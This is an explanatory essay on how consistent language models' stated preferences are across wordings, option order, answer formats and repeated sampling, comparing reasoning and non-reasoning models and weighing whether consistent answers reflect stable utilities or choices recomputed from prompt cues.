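# How consistent reasoning models' stated preferences are across wordings and question formats

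## What it means for a model to state the same preference twice

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then on examples of requests with good replies. The second stage produces an instruction-tuned model, which answers questions straight away. Further training leads a reasoning model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. People now have both kinds of model make decisions that have no correct answer, such as how much risk to take with a portfolio. Researchers have therefore begun to ask what the models prefer, and whether their answers change when the question is asked differently.

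Many current systems are hybrids, single networks that can answer with or without reasoning, depending on a setting or a marker in the prompt. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of switching modes on Qwen3-8B, a small open hybrid. Turning reasoning off cut its accuracy on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 63% to 24%, and its average output from 11,394 tokens per answer to 4,062. A hybrid counts as a reasoning model when reasoning is on. Its non-reasoning counterpart is the same model with reasoning off, or a sibling model without the reasoning training.

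A stated preference is the option a model names when asked to choose, or the rating or price it gives an option. The term does not imply that the model feels or wants anything. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), for example, uses "preference" descriptively and takes no position on subjective experience. Economists contrast stated preferences with revealed ones, which they infer from what people do. The distinction is less clear for language models. *Mind the Gap* (2026) calls the values a model endorses in the abstract "stated" and its choices in concrete scenarios "revealed". Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, treat a one-letter answer to a question about two portfolios as a revealed preference. Under the definition used here, that answer is also a stated preference, because no money changes hands.

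### Four changes that ought not to matter

A traveller can choose between two trains home. The express takes an hour and arrives on time seven days in ten. The stopping train takes ninety minutes and arrives on time nine days in ten. A traveller or model that prefers the stopping train should still prefer it after any of four kinds of change.

The first way to ask the same question again is to reword it. A researcher can write that the express runs late three days in ten and the stopping train one day in ten, or that the express runs on time seven days in ten and the stopping train nine. Each wording of the same facts is called a framing. The most common pair in experiments describes the same outcomes as gains and then as losses.

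Reordering swaps the two descriptions without changing their wording, so the express moves from option A, listed first, to option B, listed second.

A researcher can also change the elicitation format, meaning the kind of answer the question asks for. "Which train would you take?" is a forced choice. "What is the most you would pay for each ticket?" asks for prices. The model could also rate each train out of ten, or advise a friend in free text. A price or a rating implies a choice, since the model should pick the train with the higher figure. However, the formats don't all record the same information. *Mind the Gap* objects that a forced choice between two options merges strength of preference, indifference and uncertainty into a single outcome.

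Last comes the fresh sample: the same question, word for word, in a new conversation. It can bring a different answer because a model normally draws each token at random from a set of probabilities. Buchanan and Foster set out the rule. The network gives every possible next token a score, and a setting called temperature governs how strongly the scores decide the draw. If only the letters A and B have any real chance, and A's score exceeds B's by d, then at temperature T

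probability of A = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)).

With a lead of 1 and a temperature of 1, the model answers A about 73% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5 the same lead gives 88%, and as the temperature approaches zero the model answers A every time. A reasoning model samples hundreds of tokens this way before it reaches the answer letter. Two samples may then disagree because their reasoning differed, even if each line of reasoning made its own answer almost certain.

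Decision theory covers most of these cases with the principle of invariance, which Slovic (1995) states in two parts in *The Construction of Preference*. Description invariance requires that a preference not depend on how the options are described, which covers rewording and, on a natural reading, reordering. Procedure invariance requires that it not depend on the method of asking, which covers the elicitation format. Slovic notes that unless both hold, the preferences cannot be represented as maximising a utility, a single number for how good each outcome is. Neither part covers the fresh sample, because the classical theory doesn't allow for a chooser who answers the same question in two ways. Survey researchers treat this case as a matter of stability over time.

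People often fail these tests. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) held that rational preferences should not reverse when a choice is framed differently, and reported that people's preferences often do. Slovic describes an experiment on a Las Vegas casino floor that offered players one bet that would probably win a little and another that would occasionally win a lot. Of the players who chose the first bet, 87% asked a higher price to sell the second. He concluded from such results that people often construct a preference while answering, rather than reporting one they already hold, as the older theory assumed. Human answers are therefore not a standard of perfect consistency, and imperfect consistency in a model does not by itself show that it has no preferences.

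### Measuring the gap

The basic measure compares choice rates. For each question, a researcher samples the model several times under each version, notes the share of samples that pick a given option, and takes the difference between the two shares. Then

consistency = 1 − the average of these differences over all questions.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, apply this to the order of options and to the kind of explanation a prompt requests. With more than two versions, they subtract the lowest rate from the highest. Suppose a model picks the express in 9 of 10 samples when the express comes first and in 4 of 10 when it comes second. The gap is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so consistency on that question is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the rates on a second question are 8 of 10 and 7 of 10, its gap is 0.1, the average gap is 0.3 and the model's score is 0.7.

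The score reflects shifts that don't change the majority answer. A drop from 9 in 10 to 6 in 10 lowers a question's score by 0.3, although the express is the majority answer both times. Buchanan and Foster report such a pattern in their portfolio task, where the ranking of the options held fairly steady across presentations while the strength of preference changed. Counting only reversals of the majority misses these shifts and gives a narrow reversal the same weight as a complete one, so the result can be higher or lower than a gap-based score on the same data. For the two questions above, counting reversals gives 0.5, because the majority reverses on one of them, while the gaps give 0.7.

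Small samples also lower the score. Suppose a model's true rate of choosing an option is 50% in either order, so order has no effect on it. With ten samples per order, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.18, so the model scores about 0.82. With fifty samples it scores about 0.92. Chance does not lower the score of a model that picks the same option every time. Ge and colleagues took ten samples per condition and found that taking fifty made little qualitative difference, which is reassuring about the broad pattern. Still, if reasoning makes a model's answers more one-sided, its consistency score will rise somewhat even where its sensitivity to order has not changed.

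Ge and colleagues separate consistency from decisiveness, which is how one-sided a model's answers are when it gets the same prompt repeatedly. For each exact prompt, they take the share of samples that give the more common answer, then average those shares over prompts. Decisiveness runs from 0.5, an even split, to 1, where all samples for each prompt agree. Four imaginary models, each with ten samples per order, show how much decisiveness and consistency can differ.

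| Behaviour | Picks express when listed first | Picks express when listed second | Decisiveness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the express | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Always answers "A" | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Splits evenly | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Leans towards the first option | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

A model that always answers "A" is completely decisive but expresses no preference between the options. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) use the term "position lock" for a model that gives the same answer letter regardless of which option it labels. They compare it to a student who marks the first option on every paper without reading the question. If an evaluator swaps the order of the options in half the trials and looks only at the average, they will find that the model chose each option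 exactly 50% of the time and mistake this for balanced judgement.

A split between answers, even or uneven, is a different matter if it stays the same across wordings and formats. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) discuss the human ratings that developers use to train models. They allow that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, and they distinguish this from variation that depends on surface features of the question, such as its wording or the order of the options. The same distinction applies to models, so a model that picks A 75% of the time however the question is put is invariant, though not very decisive.

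### Four ways to compare reasoning with non-reasoning

To learn whether reasoning makes a difference, researchers need to compare the reasoning model with something else. They have used four designs, which do not all test the same thing.

Ge and colleagues mostly compare sibling models, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-Chat, or the "Thinking" and "Instruct" versions of Qwen3-30B. Differences between siblings can come from the reasoning itself, from the effects of reasoning training on the network, or from any other difference between the two products. Some pairs are not closely matched. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 belong to different generations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro belong to different tiers. GPT-5.1 also does no reasoning by default, according to Microsoft's developer documentation page *ReasoningEffort type*, so whether it counts as a reasoning model depends on how a study configured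 it. Open models allow closer pairs, but even their non-reasoning versions may have had some reasoning training. For example, the Allen Institute for AI began fine-tuning Olmo 3 7B Instruct from a checkpoint that had already been trained to reason.

Switching reasoning on and off in a single model leaves the trained weights unchanged, so the comparison measures the effect of writing out reasoning, not the effect of reasoning training. The model may also still reason when the mode is off. Wang and colleagues gave mathematics and science problems to three Qwen3 hybrids with reasoning disabled, and a judge model found reasoning outside the space reserved for it in 92% to 100% of the answers. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes the off mode of released hybrids as a softened form of thinking. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports that much of what a hybrid gains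 from reinforcement learning in its off mode is thinking behaviour that has leaked from the on mode. A preference question that permits only a single letter leaves far less room for written reasoning than a geometry problem does, so the leak probably matters most for free-text answers.

Some experiments introduce confounds by changing something else along with the reasoning setting. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran three sizes of GPT-5.4 with reasoning effort at "none" and at "high", but they also worded the prompt differently in the reasoning runs. Won and colleagues changed both the reasoning setting and the software they used to access the model. They report the two changes separately for two of the three models they re-measured, but could not for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

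Instead of only switching reasoning on and off, a study can vary reasoning effort, the setting by which a user asks a model to reason more or less. A steady rise in consistency from the lowest level to the highest would be more persuasive than a single contrast. But the setting doesn't fix how much a model reasons. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Reasoning models*, explains that the models adapt to the task at every level and spend fewer tokens on simple tasks, so they may reason little about a choice between two trains even at high effort. Hu and Wang (2026), who compared three effort levels on two open OpenAI models, make a similar point in their title, *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*. The same label can also mean different things for different companies' models. The documentation that UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, publishes for its Inspect testing software shows that "minimal"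 and "low" become the same instruction for xAI's Grok models, some of which cannot stop reasoning at all.

Counting tokens is a better check than reading labels, provided the count includes hidden reasoning. In *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Gemini's visible answers were slightly shorter at the highest setting (47.9 tokens) than at the lowest (52.1), although the metadata for the highest setting recorded hidden reasoning. Length is also ambiguous because, as Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) point out, a shorter trace may show only that the model stopped sooner.

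The oldest and easiest method is to tell an ordinary model to think step by step, or forbid it to. This can be done with any model and leaves the weights unchanged. But the instruction itself changes the wording, which is a problem in a study of whether wording matters, and a model without reasoning training may only produce longer text. Reasons that a model writes after its answer letter also cannot have influenced that letter. Ge and colleagues asked some models for a choice "plus" an explanation and acknowledge that they did not separate explaining first from choosing first. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) put the reasoning before the choice, allowing up to 768 tokens of it, and then repeated the experiment on one model with reasoning forbidden. Agreement between the two option orders was 81.6% with reasoning and 87.7% without it. The comparison covers only one model and one kind of question,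 but the result is a reason not to assume that more written reasoning always means more consistency.

The first question is whether reasoning models are more consistent than non-reasoning models, and under which of the four changes. The second is what any extra consistency shows. According to the stable-utility account, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues defend in *Utility Engineering* (2025), consistent answers express lasting values that the model attaches to outcomes. According to the recomputation account, the model works out each answer anew from cues in the prompt's text, such as a stated payoff or a loaded word, and the answers agree because the versions of the question share those cues. A model that names the stopping train in either order, in both wordings and on every sample may attach a lasting value to punctuality, or it may have repeated the same calculation from the same figures.

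## The case that consistent answers express stable utilities

Mazeika and colleagues argue that a large model's answers to thousands of separately asked questions, on subjects as different as kayaks and carbon taxes, fit a single scale of better and worse. They see this consistency as evidence of a value system, which becomes more coherent as models become more capable. Earlier studies, they say, tended to treat a model's opinions as isolated answers, and some researchers attributed them to accidents of the training data.

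The utilities in *Utility Engineering* only rank outcomes and do not imply a commitment to utilitarian ethics.

### From forced choices to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues begin with 500 short descriptions of states of the world. In some, the model itself receives something, such as a kayak or $500,000. In others, global poverty falls by a tenth or an asteroid devastates the Earth. The researchers show the model two of these as options A and B, ask which state of the world it would prefer, and allow only a letter as the answer. They ask each question 20 times, ten in each order, and record how often the model chooses each outcome.

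Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so the default procedure asks about only roughly 9,000 of them. It starts with a random selection, fits provisional utilities, and then adds pairs of outcomes that have similar estimated utilities and have had few comparisons.

A Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, turns the win rates into utilities. It gives each outcome a normally distributed utility instead of a fixed one, with a mean μ and a variance σ². On each occasion, it is as if the language model drew one value for x and one for y and named the outcome with the higher draw. The draws are independent, so the difference between them is also normally distributed, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ²(x) + σ²(y). The chance that x beats y is therefore

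P(x beats y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

Suppose x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0, and both variances are 1. The difference in means is 1, dividing by √2 gives 0.71, and Φ(0.71) is about 0.76, so the language model should pick x over y in about 15 of 20 answers. If a third outcome, z, has a mean of −1 and a variance of 1, the same formula gives y a 76% chance of being picked over z, and x a 92% chance. The researchers can predict how often the model will pick x over z without ever having asked it to compare them.

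*Utility Engineering* tests the utilities on pairs left out of the fitting. GPT-4o's utilities correctly predict which option it favours in 92.0% of those pairs. Across the models tested, 18 open and five proprietary, this accuracy rises with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, become rarer as MMLU scores increase, and make up less than 1% of sampled triads in the largest models. Random choices would produce a cycle in one triad out of four.

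The researchers also checked whether the utilities behave as decision theory requires when outcomes are uncertain. For example, an even chance of $100 or nothing should have a utility halfway between the utilities of the two outcomes. The error in meeting this requirement shrinks as models become more capable, even when the prompt states no probabilities. The utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, for instance, is close to the average utility of the possible candidates winning, weighted by their chances, although the question contains no figures the model could multiply to get that result. In another test, models answered open questions in their own words, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

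### Rewordings, labels and order

An ordering could be coherent and still depend on the particular prompt. Mazeika and colleagues therefore refitted the utilities after making changes that should make no difference. They translated the questions and outcomes into six other languages, altered capitals, punctuation and spacing, and introduced typing errors. They also rephrased the question, replaced the labels A and B with pairs such as Red and Blue or One and Two, and placed the question inside long records of software work. For each pair of versions, they calculated the correlation between the mean utilities. They plot the coefficients as heatmaps and describe them in the text only as high or strong. The more exact figure in the paper, a correlation above 0.99, comes from a separate test in which they varied the temperature but not the wording.

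A high correlation is limited evidence of invariance, because utilities can correlate closely across wordings even when some preferences reverse. Suppose four outcomes have utilities of −10, −9, 9 and 10 under one wording and −9, −10, 10 and 9 under another. The two lists correlate at 0.99, but the preference reverses within both close pairs. When outcomes range from an asteroid strike to a gift of half a million dollars, any two lists of utilities that agree on the extremes will correlate well. The rephrasings also changed the wording of the question but not the descriptions of the outcomes, so they do not test whether preferences change when the same outcome is described as a gain or as a loss.

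The checks on wording and labels covered only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are not reasoning models, and the main experiments list no reasoning models either. Applying the result to reasoning models is therefore an inference. It is a natural one if coherence comes with capability, but a reasoning model's answers might also be consistent because of the reasoning it writes before answering. GPT-4o replied with one letter, so its consistency could not have come from written reasoning.

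Mazeika and colleagues conclude that when a model always answers "A", whichever option comes first, it is expressing indifference in the only way the prompt allows. Offered a car or $3,000, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. When the sum was raised to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when the sum was lowered to $1,000, it chose the car in both. The researchers average the two orders, so that always answering "A" counts as an even split, and find that this makes the utilities markedly better at predicting unseen answers across a wide range of models.

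The car example fits their reading, since the lock appears between two sums at which GPT-4o has clear and opposite preferences. But a constant pull towards "A" would produce much the same pattern even in a model with a mild preference. Suppose that at temperature 1 the pull adds 3 to A's score, and the preference adds 1 to the score of the preferred outcome's letter. The model then answers "A" 98% of the time when the preferred outcome is option A, and 88% of the time when it is option B. Averaged over the two orders, the preferred outcome wins 55% of the time, compared with 73% without the pull. Averaging removes the bias from the total, but it can make a real preference look like near-indifference.

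### Twenty newer models

*AI Revealed Preferences* extends the evidence to reasoning models. Its researchers tested 20 models from ten providers. Nine always reasoned, two reasoned when they judged it useful, and nine ran without reasoning. One set of choices used 200 Quora-style questions in ten categories, such as troubleshooting and ethical judgement. The other used 180 tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of work from real occupations. The model named its choice on the first line and then had to answer the chosen question or begin the chosen task. The researchers call these preferences revealed because the choice has a consequence, but the first line is still a stated preference in the sense used here.

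Each model compared 900 pairs of Quora questions and 720 pairs of GDPval tasks. Wherever a model had compared three items with one another, the researchers checked for a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. They then correlated the logarithm of cycle frequency with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite rating of capability. On the Quora questions the correlation was −0.67, so more capable models tended to contradict themselves less often. Replacing the index with six other measures, including release date, gave correlations between −0.64 and −0.82 on the Quora questions and between −0.41 and −0.63 on the GDPval tasks.

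Some of this reflects position bias. A model that strongly favours whichever option comes first can produce cycles even if it ranks the items consistently. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without the models that would choose one position at least 76% of the time when the options were equally attractive. On the Quora set, 14 models remained and the correlation weakened to −0.60, which was still statistically significant. The rank correlation weakened to −0.43, which was not significant. On GDPval, 13 models remained and the correlation was −0.25, also not significant (p = 0.42). With so few models, the 95% interval for GDPval runs from about −0.70 to +0.35, so the trend there may be absent or as strong as on the Quora set.

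*AI Revealed Preferences* treats the unfiltered figures as more representative, arguing that a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for describing how models choose, but less helpful for deciding whether they have stable utilities, because a tendency to pick the first option is not a value attached to an outcome. If that tendency weakens in better models, their choices will become more coherent without any change in what they value. When a model still answers "A" after the options swap places, *Utility Engineering* counts this as indifference, whereas in *AI Revealed Preferences* it can add to the count of cycles.

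Position bias may also depend on whether a model reasons. All six models that the filter removed from the Quora set ran without reasoning, as did six of the seven that it removed from GDPval. On the Elo scale, borrowed from chess ratings, the average bias on the Quora set was 94 points for models that always or sometimes reasoned and 230 for those that never did. On GDPval the averages were 101 and 417. The researchers suggest that thinking lets a model consider both options more fully. However, the comparison doesn't separate reasoning from general capability, since the 11 models that reasoned average about 42 on the capability index and the other nine about 26. Only three non-reasoning models remain in each set after the filter, so the filtered results mostly compare reasoning models with each other.

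These experiments show that a model's choices are consistent with one another across different questions, but not that the choices stay the same when a question is reworded, because the researchers did not test reworded questions.

### From consistency to utilities

The argument for stable utilities can be put as three premises and a conclusion.

1. A model's answers to separate questions fit one ordering of outcomes.
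2. The ordering stays nearly the same when the prompt changes in ways that leave the outcomes alone.
3. Lasting values attached to those outcomes explain this better than chance, or the surface features of the prompts, would.
4. The model therefore probably has such values and draws on them when it answers.

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, disputes the claim that the answers fit one ordering. He argues that because language models work by calculating probabilities for the next word, their preferences over actions must be intransitive and exploitable. A defender can accept this, because cycles can be inevitable and still occur at a rate below 1%, and a Thurstonian model already allows for noise. The account needs only an ordering regular enough to predict new choices, which is a lower standard than ideal rationality.

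Evidence that wording matters is harder to dismiss. In *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), models played games in which one player divides a sum between itself and another. Most models favoured equal splits, but changes to the prompt, such as masking the social context, reliably moved them towards maximising their own payoff. A defender of stable utilities can reply that masking the context changes the situation, not just the wording, because a prompt that mentions no other person gives the model nobody to treat fairly. But this reply weakens the case for stable utilities, because the more of the prompt the defender counts as part of the outcome, the easier it is to find utilities that fit.

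Taken to its limit, this becomes the objection that a utility function can fit almost any set of choices. A traveller who always takes whichever train is listed first on the timetable looks inconsistent, but a utility function fits those choices perfectly if "the express, listed first" and "the express, listed second" count as different outcomes. Philosophers have even tried to give a decision theory to duty-based ethics, which forbids some acts regardless of their results. *Duty And Doubt* discusses such attempts, including *Duty and knowledge* (Isaacs, 2014), and notes that Isaacs does not endorse his own. *Utility Engineering* concedes that utilities can represent absolute duties only by using infinite values. If the framework is this flexible, a good fit may reveal little about the chooser.

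Mazeika and colleagues did not allow themselves this freedom. They fixed the 500 outcomes in advance and gave each one a mean and a variance, with no adjustment for where the outcome appeared in the prompt. They fitted these roughly 1,000 numbers to some 9,000 comparisons and used them to predict others. They also fitted utilities to a hypothetical model that answered "A" or "B" at random. Those utilities predicted 50.3% of its unseen choices, no better than chance, while the utilities fitted to GPT-4o predicted 92.0% of its unseen choices. The objection therefore fails in this form, because not every set of answers yields utilities that predict new choices.

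A good fit to a utility model rules out noise, but it does not rule out a fixed rule that reads the answer off the text, which is what the recomputation account proposes. For example, a program could score every word in a dictionary for pleasantness and always pick the option with the higher total. Its choices would never form a cycle except through ties, and they would stay the same when the options were swapped or relabeled. With a dictionary in each language, they could also stay the same across translations. Utilities fitted to these choices would predict unseen ones almost perfectly, even though the program does not understand what the options mean.

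A defender could answer that having utilities only means following a rule that ranks every outcome consistently. Decision theory offers some support for this. Easwaran's *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* describes an orthodox view on which preference comes first, and a theorem then shows that a probability function and a utility function can represent any preferences that meet certain axioms. On that view, a utility summarises choices and need not cause them. But the word-scoring program also has utilities in this sense, so defenders of the stable-utility account must also claim that the model holds values for outcomes and that these values guide its answers. An experiment that improves or worsens one option in steps can help test whether choices follow the outcome.

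Evidence from inside the network bears more directly on this stronger claim. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple statistical models, to predict an outcome's utility from the network's internal activity as it processes the description. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, the probes did little better than chance. In one with 70 billion, they came close to the accuracy of the utilities fitted to the choices themselves. The larger network therefore carries information about how it will rank an outcome before it processes the alternative, as one would expect if it attached a value to each outcome. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a probe may pick up information the network never uses, so to establish that it does attach such values, researchers must also edit the relevant activity and see whether the output changes. In their main example, a network that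 plays the board game Othello, such edits changed the predicted moves as expected. For utilities, the equivalent would be to raise the internal value of the kayak and see whether the model begins to choose it.

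## The case that consistent answers are worked out afresh each time

The word-scoring program gives the same answer twice because it performs the same operation on the same words. A language model is far more capable, but its consistency could have a similar source. Let q be one version of a question, c(q) the cues in it that the model uses, and f the rule by which the trained network turns cues into an answer. According to the recomputation account,

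answer(q) = f(c(q)).

Models sample their answers, so f gives a probability for each possible answer rather than a single answer. Two versions of a question with the same cues get the same probabilities, however much their wording differs. A rewording that changes the cues may change the probabilities, even if the options stay the same.

The formula needs a restriction, because a network's output always depends on its input. If every word of the prompt counted as a cue, the formula would fit any model. Anyone who holds the account must name a few cues in advance and show that the answer follows them. They must also deny that the model carries a value for each outcome from one question to the next. On the stable-utility account, the model reads the prompt to identify the options, then compares values it already attaches to them.

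### A choice with a sum in it, and one without

Suppose a model can choose between a 70% chance of $100 and a sure $60. The gamble has the higher expected payoff, at 0.7 × $100 = $70. A researcher then rewords the question so that the model starts with $100 and must accept either a 30% chance of losing all $100 or a certain loss of $40. The expected amounts left are the same as before, at $100 − 0.3 × $100 = $70 for the gamble and $100 − $40 = $60 for the certain loss. A model that calculates the expected payoffs and picks the higher one will choose the gamble both times, and in any other wording from which it can recover the figures.

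Written reasoning could help the model recover these cues. If the prompt describes a wheel with ten equal sectors, three of them blank, a model that answers at once may rely on a general impression of the text. A model that writes out steps can count seven winning sectors and multiply as before. On the recomputation account, reasoning makes answers more consistent by helping the model extract the same cues from more wordings, and the gain should be largest on questions that involve calculation.

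The probabilities and payoffs alone don't determine the choice. Someone who values money by its square root would score a 70% chance of $100 at 0.7 × √100 = 7 and a sure $60 at √60, about 7.7, and would take the $60. To choose the gamble, the model must also apply a rule, such as taking the option with the higher expected payoff. It learns that rule in training and keeps it between questions. On the recomputation account, the model keeps this rule but no values attached to the outcomes.

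Now suppose a government can protect either a small faith's freedom to worship on a piece of land or an endangered frog's only breeding ground, which is on the same land. The model can't choose between these by multiplying, as it can between gambles. If it has lasting values for religious freedom and for species, it should still choose as consistently as it does between gambles, unless it values the two about equally. If it has to assemble reasons from whatever the prompt brings up, its reasoning may focus on extinction under one wording and persecution under another, and its answers should vary more.

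### Payoffs, stray text and famous experiments

The cues could be relevant content, such as payoffs, probabilities, or the number of people an option helps. A model that recomputes its answers from these is responding to the substance of the choice, so its answers will stay the same under any rewording that preserves the facts. This version of the account is the hardest to distinguish from stable utilities.

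The cues could also be features irrelevant to the merits of the options, such as a label, a position in the list or a pleasant word. For example, a model might always pick the option with the largest dollar figure. It would pick a gamble described as a 70% chance of $100, and pick it again when the prompt describes a 30% chance of losing $100. It would look consistent and good at arithmetic. But it would still pick the gamble if the chance of winning dropped to 50%, which would make the gamble worth only $50.

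A model may also recognise the question. Psychologists and economists have discussed the classic experiments on choice for decades, and a model trained on their writing may have seen the exact wording many times, along with an explanation of which answers count as inconsistent. It could then give matching answers to both framings because it recognises a test of framing, or reproduce the human pattern because it has learned that pattern from the literature. Either way, the result would be weak evidence of how it answers an unfamiliar question.

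Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), reject memorisation as a general explanation of what language models do. Their example is Othello, which has far too many possible games for a network to have memorised the legal positions. That argument is much weaker for famous choice problems, which are few and widely reprinted. Researchers can guard against recognition by inventing new stories and numbers, which is safer than asking a model whether it remembers the original. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, had models play survey respondents and compared their combined answers with published results. The models declined to recite the published tables, but Doudkin notes that they could still have retrieved the figures and adjusted them.

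In nine comparisons from the same experiments, Doudkin skipped the simulated people and asked the model directly what share of the population would choose each option. The direct question came closer to the real survey every time, with an average error of 6.27 percentage points against 12.39 for the simulated panel. Close agreement with the survey therefore does not show that a model simulated individuals. Doudkin, who works for the company Minds AI Labs, studied imagined respondents rather than models' own preferences, but agreement between two answers to a preference question also reveals little about how the model produced them.

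### How people construct preferences

The recomputation account has a precedent in research on human preferences. Slovic repeats Tversky and Richard Thaler's story about three baseball umpires. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Preferences might likewise be facts that people report imperfectly, facts they know directly, or things they form when asked. Slovic accepts the third view for important, complex or unfamiliar choices, such as those between jobs, homes or surgical treatments, and argues that people make these choices with whatever strategy suits the question.

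Choices that people work out on the spot can still follow a rule. In a 1975 experiment, Slovic had people adjust pairs of options, such as two baseball players described by their batting averages and home runs, until the two seemed equally good. In a later session, the same people chose between the options they had matched. If they were indifferent, they should have chosen at random, but they tended to choose the option that was better on the more important attribute, such as batting average. This rule gave them a good reason for their choices, although they had judged the options equally good. The matching may have been the less faithful answer, and the choice may have expressed a real preference. Slovic's results do not show which of the two conflicting answers is true, or whether either is.

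*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) found that an arbitrary number affected how much people would pay for products but hardly affected which product they valued more. The researchers showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then gave the most they would pay. Those whose numbers fell in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet nearly all the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

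The researchers then tested something with no market price, an unpleasant noise played through headphones. They first asked some of their 132 participants whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. When the participants later named the least they would accept, the first group asked for about 40 cents on average and the other for about 60, and the gap had not closed after nine trials. Both groups still wanted more money for longer sounds. Over the whole experiment, the average price was 28 cents for ten seconds, 49 for thirty and 66 for sixty. Anyone who saw only that prices rose with duration would have inferred that the participants had a well-defined dislike of the noise.

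Later work suggests caution about the size of the effect. A meta-analysis of 53 studies by Maniadis found that arbitrary numbers had a moderate influence on prices, smaller than the early experiments reported. Maniadis, Tufano and List also tried to replicate the original finding and reported that they had failed. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that the new data agreed with the old.

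Ariely and colleagues attribute the consistency of people's answers to memory. A person's first answer may be arbitrary, but they remember it and keep later answers in line with it. This explanation cannot apply to a model that receives each question in a new conversation, because it has no earlier answer to match. When a model's answers to separate questions fit one scale, as Mazeika and colleagues found, the consistency must come from the trained network or from cues that the prompts share. This favours stable utilities, although a fixed rule for reading cues would also explain it.

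It therefore matters whether an experimenter asks the questions in one conversation or in separate ones. In one study that Ariely and colleagues discuss, people would pay about as much to clean up one polluted lake in Ontario as to clean up all of them. Valuations depend much more on quantity when the same person prices both the small amount and the large one. A model with its previous answers in context can likewise make the next one fit them, so its preferences may look more coherent in a long conversation than in separate ones.

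### Constructed, genuine and absent preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues apply this research to human annotators' ratings, which they sort into four classes. An annotator who gives very different scores to a routine greeting has a non-attitude, meaning no preference lies behind the scores. A constructed preference draws on real considerations but depends on which ones the question brings to mind. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the question, as when one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. The fourth class is genuine preferences, which can be strong or weak.

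When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

In their scheme, a genuine preference tends to last over time, survive equivalent wordings, predict what the person actually chooses, and fit with the person's related attitudes. They expect constructed preferences, which shift with the context, to fail some of these tests. The scheme doesn't clearly account for a preference that someone constructs in the same way every time. A model that calculates the expected value of the same gamble afresh each time would pass the tests of time and wording, and so would look genuine. Only prediction of other choices and fit with related attitudes could then distinguish a lasting value from a reliable calculation, and even they couldn't if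 the calculation also covered the other choices.

### Whether a reliable rule is itself a preference

There may be no difference between having a stable preference and working out the same answer each time. A woman who hates cruelty works out from the facts of each case whether someone has been cruel, rather than consulting a list of cruel acts. Few people would conclude that she therefore lacks a stable value. A defender of stable utilities can say the same of a model, and argue that a lasting disposition to compute the same choice is a preference.

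Some philosophy of mind supports this reply. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them explains its behaviour well. The system need not contain an internal state for each desire. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that models sometimes use new names to refer to new things, and that anyone with some confidence in interpretationism should treat this as evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, also give priority to behaviour, and consider attempts to match patterns inside a network to beliefs or desires too fragile to settle the question alone.

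Representationalists also require a desire to involve an internal state that represents something and helps cause what the system does. Goldstein and Levinstein, who are sympathetic to the idea that models have desires, find good evidence that language models represent the world, but regard it as an open question whether the models have robust dispositions to act. They think the answer depends on whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive, but the evidence as a whole inconclusive.

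The dispute would be only verbal if both sides agreed on what a model does in every case and how it does it, and disagreed only about the word "preference". For gambles over money, the dispute is nearly verbal. A model that takes the higher expected payoff and a model whose utility rises in direct proportion to money will make the same choice between any two gambles, so no experiment limited to such gambles can tell them apart by their answers, however many wordings it uses.

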